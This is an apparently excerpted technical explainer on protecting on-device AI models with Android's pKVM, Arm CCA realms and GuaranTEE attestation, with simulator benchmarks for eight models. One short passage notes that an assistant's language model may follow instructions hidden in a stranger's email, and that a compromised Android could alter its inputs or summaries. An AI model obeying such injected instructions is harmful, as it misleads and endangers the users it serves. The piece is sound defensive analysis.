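Samsung's related feature, KEEP, gives each app its own encrypted storage. It holds the routines and preferences that the AI features on Galaxy phones learn about their users. Like AISeal's database, it protects personal data but does not protect the model.

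### What follows for the model's integrity

As long as the model runs outside the virtual machine, AISeal does nothing to stop an attacker in Android from altering it. Any personal data the model needs also has to leave the virtual machine.

Moving the model into the protected virtual machine would protect its weights in memory, as in ASGARD. The virtual machine would still have to check the model file when loading it. According to the Android Open Source Project, if someone alters a signed disk image that Android shares with a protected virtual machine, the system inside gets an error when it reads the altered part. The virtual machine's encrypted storage gives no such error, so a model should come in a signed image or carry its own signature.

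Google has a reason to check the model's integrity even if it cares only about keeping the user's data secret. If a hostile Android supplies an altered model and the virtual machine loads it unchecked, that model has access to the user's messages. AISeal's outbound controls should let only the final answer through, but the altered model generates that answer and could hide a password in it.

An attacker can also steer an assistant without touching the model. A language model may follow instructions hidden in an email from a stranger. A compromised Android could add false appointments to the data on its way to the database, or change the summary after it comes out. Isolation and signatures do not detect these attacks.

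Direct access to the NPU would bring back ASGARD's problem with false interrupts. The Android Open Source Project states that these should cause only a denial of service, but in ASGARD they could also lead to a wrong answer.

### What pKVM's certification covers

pKVM has a level 5 certificate under SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. As Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* explains, the testing laboratory Dekra examined the hypervisor under a scheme called TrustCB SESIP. Level 5 includes the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. A product at this level should withstand skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

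This is stronger evidence than the written security arguments in many of the research papers, because outside experts tested the hypervisor. But a model in AISeal, like one in ASGARD, would depend on much more than the hypervisor. For instance, a certified hypervisor would not help against MediaTek's start-up flaws, because an attacker can exploit them before pKVM is running.

Android also permits other hypervisors, which pKVM's certificate does not cover. Google plans to require phone makers to use isolation certified to the same level for "various security operations", but its announcement gives no date and does not list the operations.

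### How CCA isolates a realm

TrustZone divides a chip into two worlds, and CCA adds two more. The realm world holds protected virtual machines, called realms. The root world holds the secure monitor. The hardware checks every memory access against a fixed set of rules, which Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, set out as follows:

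| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CCA's main advantage over pKVM, which depends on a sound secure world, is a barrier that keeps even an attacker who has taken over the secure world from reaching a realm. The root world remains a weak point because it can reach everything, so a start-up attack like Ledger's on the Dimensity 7300 would expose realms too.

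The ordinary hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time a realm gets. It sends its requests to a small program in the realm world, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), which checks them before carrying them out. Once the hypervisor has given a page to a realm, it can take the page back but cannot read or change what the realm stored there. The pages need not be adjacent, and a realm can grow as large as the phone's memory allows. CCA thus avoids the memory shortage that led to split designs such as DarkneTZ. Researchers have also formally verified the RMM, proving mathematically that its design meets its specification.

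It is unclear whether any phone on sale in late 2026 supports CCA. In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that no compatible hardware existed. *Extending Confidential Computing for Android*, from the documentation of the open-source project Islet, describes a version of Android 15 that can run parts of an app in a realm, but this version runs on a simulated phone. Google has allowed for CCA, since the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview* defines a protected virtual machine as one that runs in either the normal world or the realm world.

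### GuaranTEE: checking a phone before sending it a model

Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *GUARANTEE*, designed a way for a model's provider to check a phone before trusting it with the model. A third party that both sides trust publishes a realm image, which contains a Linux system and the inference software. The exchange then works as follows:

1. An app on the phone downloads the image and asks the hypervisor to start a realm from it.
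2. The RMM copies the image into the realm's memory and computes a hash of it, called the initial measurement. Once the RMM activates the realm, the hypervisor can add nothing more.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the provider, and the provider asks for an attestation report.
4. The RMM assembles the report from two signed parts. The platform token describes the chip and its firmware, and a security module in the hardware signs it. The realm token contains the realm's measurements, and the RMM signs it.
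5. The provider checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the values it expects. If everything matches, it sends the model through the encrypted connection.
6. The realm reads inputs from normal memory, runs the model and writes the answers back to normal memory.

Suppose an attacker adds code to the realm image that would copy the model to Android. The altered realm can start, but its initial measurement differs from the expected one, so the provider doesn't send the model. The attacker could try to forge a realm token with the right measurement and sign it with their own key. This fails because the platform token contains a hash of the genuine public key for the realm token, and only the hardware module can sign a platform token.

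The exchange also protects integrity because, as in ASGARD, the model comes directly from the provider.

A provider can build a limit on time or on the number of answers into the realm's software, much like VeCoDI's limit on inferences.

### What a fresh challenge prevents

The signatures on a report do not expire. Without a further safeguard, an attacker could save the report from an unaltered realm, start an altered realm the next day and send the provider the old report. The realm token therefore includes a challenge, a value of up to 64 bytes that the provider chooses anew for each request:

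*realm token = Sign(realm key; challenge, initial measurement, later measurements)*

If the provider's challenge was 2704 yesterday and is 8351 today, yesterday's report contains the wrong number, and the attacker cannot change it without invalidating the signature. In practice, the challenge must be long and random so nobody can obtain a report for it in advance. Islet's sample code uses the fixed text "my-challenge" to show how the function works, but a real service that copied this would accept old reports.

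A fresh report could still come from the wrong device. If an intact phone answers requests from strangers, an attacker might forward the provider's challenge to it and return its report as their own. Islet uses RA-TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the set-up of the encrypted connection, so the provider knows that the realm in the report is the one that will receive the model.

### What the measurement leaves out

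The initial measurement covers only what the RMM loads before the realm starts. For anything loaded later, CCA provides four more slots, which software in the realm can extend but not overwrite. If a slot holds the value *m* and the software loads a component with the hash *h*, the new value is

*m′ = H(m ‖ h)*

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software that has loaded a harmful component cannot return the slot to its earlier value, because it would need to find an input that produces a chosen hash. Islet uses one slot for the operating system's main image and another for the app and its supporting packages.

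None of these values covers the model, which arrives after the provider has accepted the report. The provider knows which model it sent, but a phone may save the model and load it again a week later. Islet saves it in Android's encrypted storage, which does not detect altered or outdated blocks. The app could hash the model each time it is loaded and add the hash to an unused slot, so that the next report would reveal a change. Checking the provider's signature on the file would also reveal changes, even without a connection, but it would not stop a rollback to an older signed version.

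Islet's storage key has to stay the same when a realm is updated, so it depends on the realm's developer and not on the exact version. An older version with a known flaw might therefore be able to open the same storage, unless the phone enforces a minimum version.

The measurement also does not cover inputs or answers. In GuaranTEE's prototype, the app and the realm exchange them through a shared folder, where a hostile Android system could replace a photograph or a label. Siby and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving realms secure access to peripherals. Unlike VeCoDI, GuaranTEE does not sign individual answers.

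### Eight models on a simulator

Siby and colleagues could not test the attestation exchange, because Arm's simulator lacked the hardware module that signs the platform token. They tested only inference, with a 16 MB version of the image classifier MobileNet. The simulator counts a program's instructions accurately but does not show how long they would take on a real chip. Classifying an image took 361.6 million instructions in a realm, about 1.6 times the 222.2 million it took in an ordinary virtual machine. Most of the increase comes from interrupts, which have to pass through the secure monitor and the RMM to reach the hypervisor.

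With a 98 MB image, starting a realm took almost 27 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine, and with a 139 MB image it took 37.5 times as many. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the image small.

In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues, largely the same team, ran eight models on the simulator. The table gives the number of instructions, in millions, for loading the model, reading one input, running the model and writing the answer.

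| Model | Input | Size | In a realm | In an ordinary virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Image | 9 MB | 105.9 | 87.8 |
| MobileNet | Image | 16 MB | 351.8 | 289.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Image | 44 MB | 442.8 | 363.2 |
| Inception v3 | Image | 95 MB | 8,717 | 7,201 |
| VGG | Speech | 261 MB | 6,713 | 5,718 |
| GPT-2 | Text | 177 MB | 13,145 | 10,726 |
| GPT-2 Large | Text | 898 MB | 76,412 | 62,156 |
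| TinyLlama-1.1B | Text | 1,169 MB | 97,433 | 81,906 |

According to the paper, the overhead is 17% to 22%. Exchanging data with Android took up to 133% more instructions in a realm, but the exchange is a tiny part of the total.

For MobileNet, the overhead fell from about 60% in the first paper to 21% in the second, mostly because the ordinary virtual machine used as the baseline needed more instructions (222.2 million in 2024 and 289.3 million in 2025). The number of instructions in the realm hardly changed (361.6 million and 351.8 million), so the drop doesn't show a large improvement in CCA. The first paper's baseline also varied widely between runs, so the later figure is probably the better estimate.

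Neither figure predicts the delay on a phone, because the simulator does not realistically model caches or memory access, which strongly affects the speed of language models. Abdollahi and colleagues call their results preliminary.

To measure the privacy benefit, they tested membership inference, the attack that DarkneTZ was built to resist. They compared an attacker who has the weights, as in an ordinary virtual machine, with one who sees only the labels that a realm returns. Hiding the weights lowered the attacker's success rate by 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet-18, an average of 8.3.

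The effect of hiding the weights from the attacker varied widely between tests. With AlexNet and CIFAR-100, the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In another test, with CIFAR-10, it rose from 57.3% to 67.9%. Having the weights should not hurt an attacker, who can ignore them, so the attack that used them was probably poorly tuned for that case. The experiment also assumes that a realm keeps the weights hidden. Neither team tried to alter a model inside a realm.

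All eight models ran on the main processor. Abdollahi and colleagues describe secure access to GPUs and NPUs as a planned addition to CCA. A phone would need this access to run larger language models, which are too slow on the main processor alone. The same addition could let a realm take images directly from a camera, which would protect part of the path between the sensor and the model.
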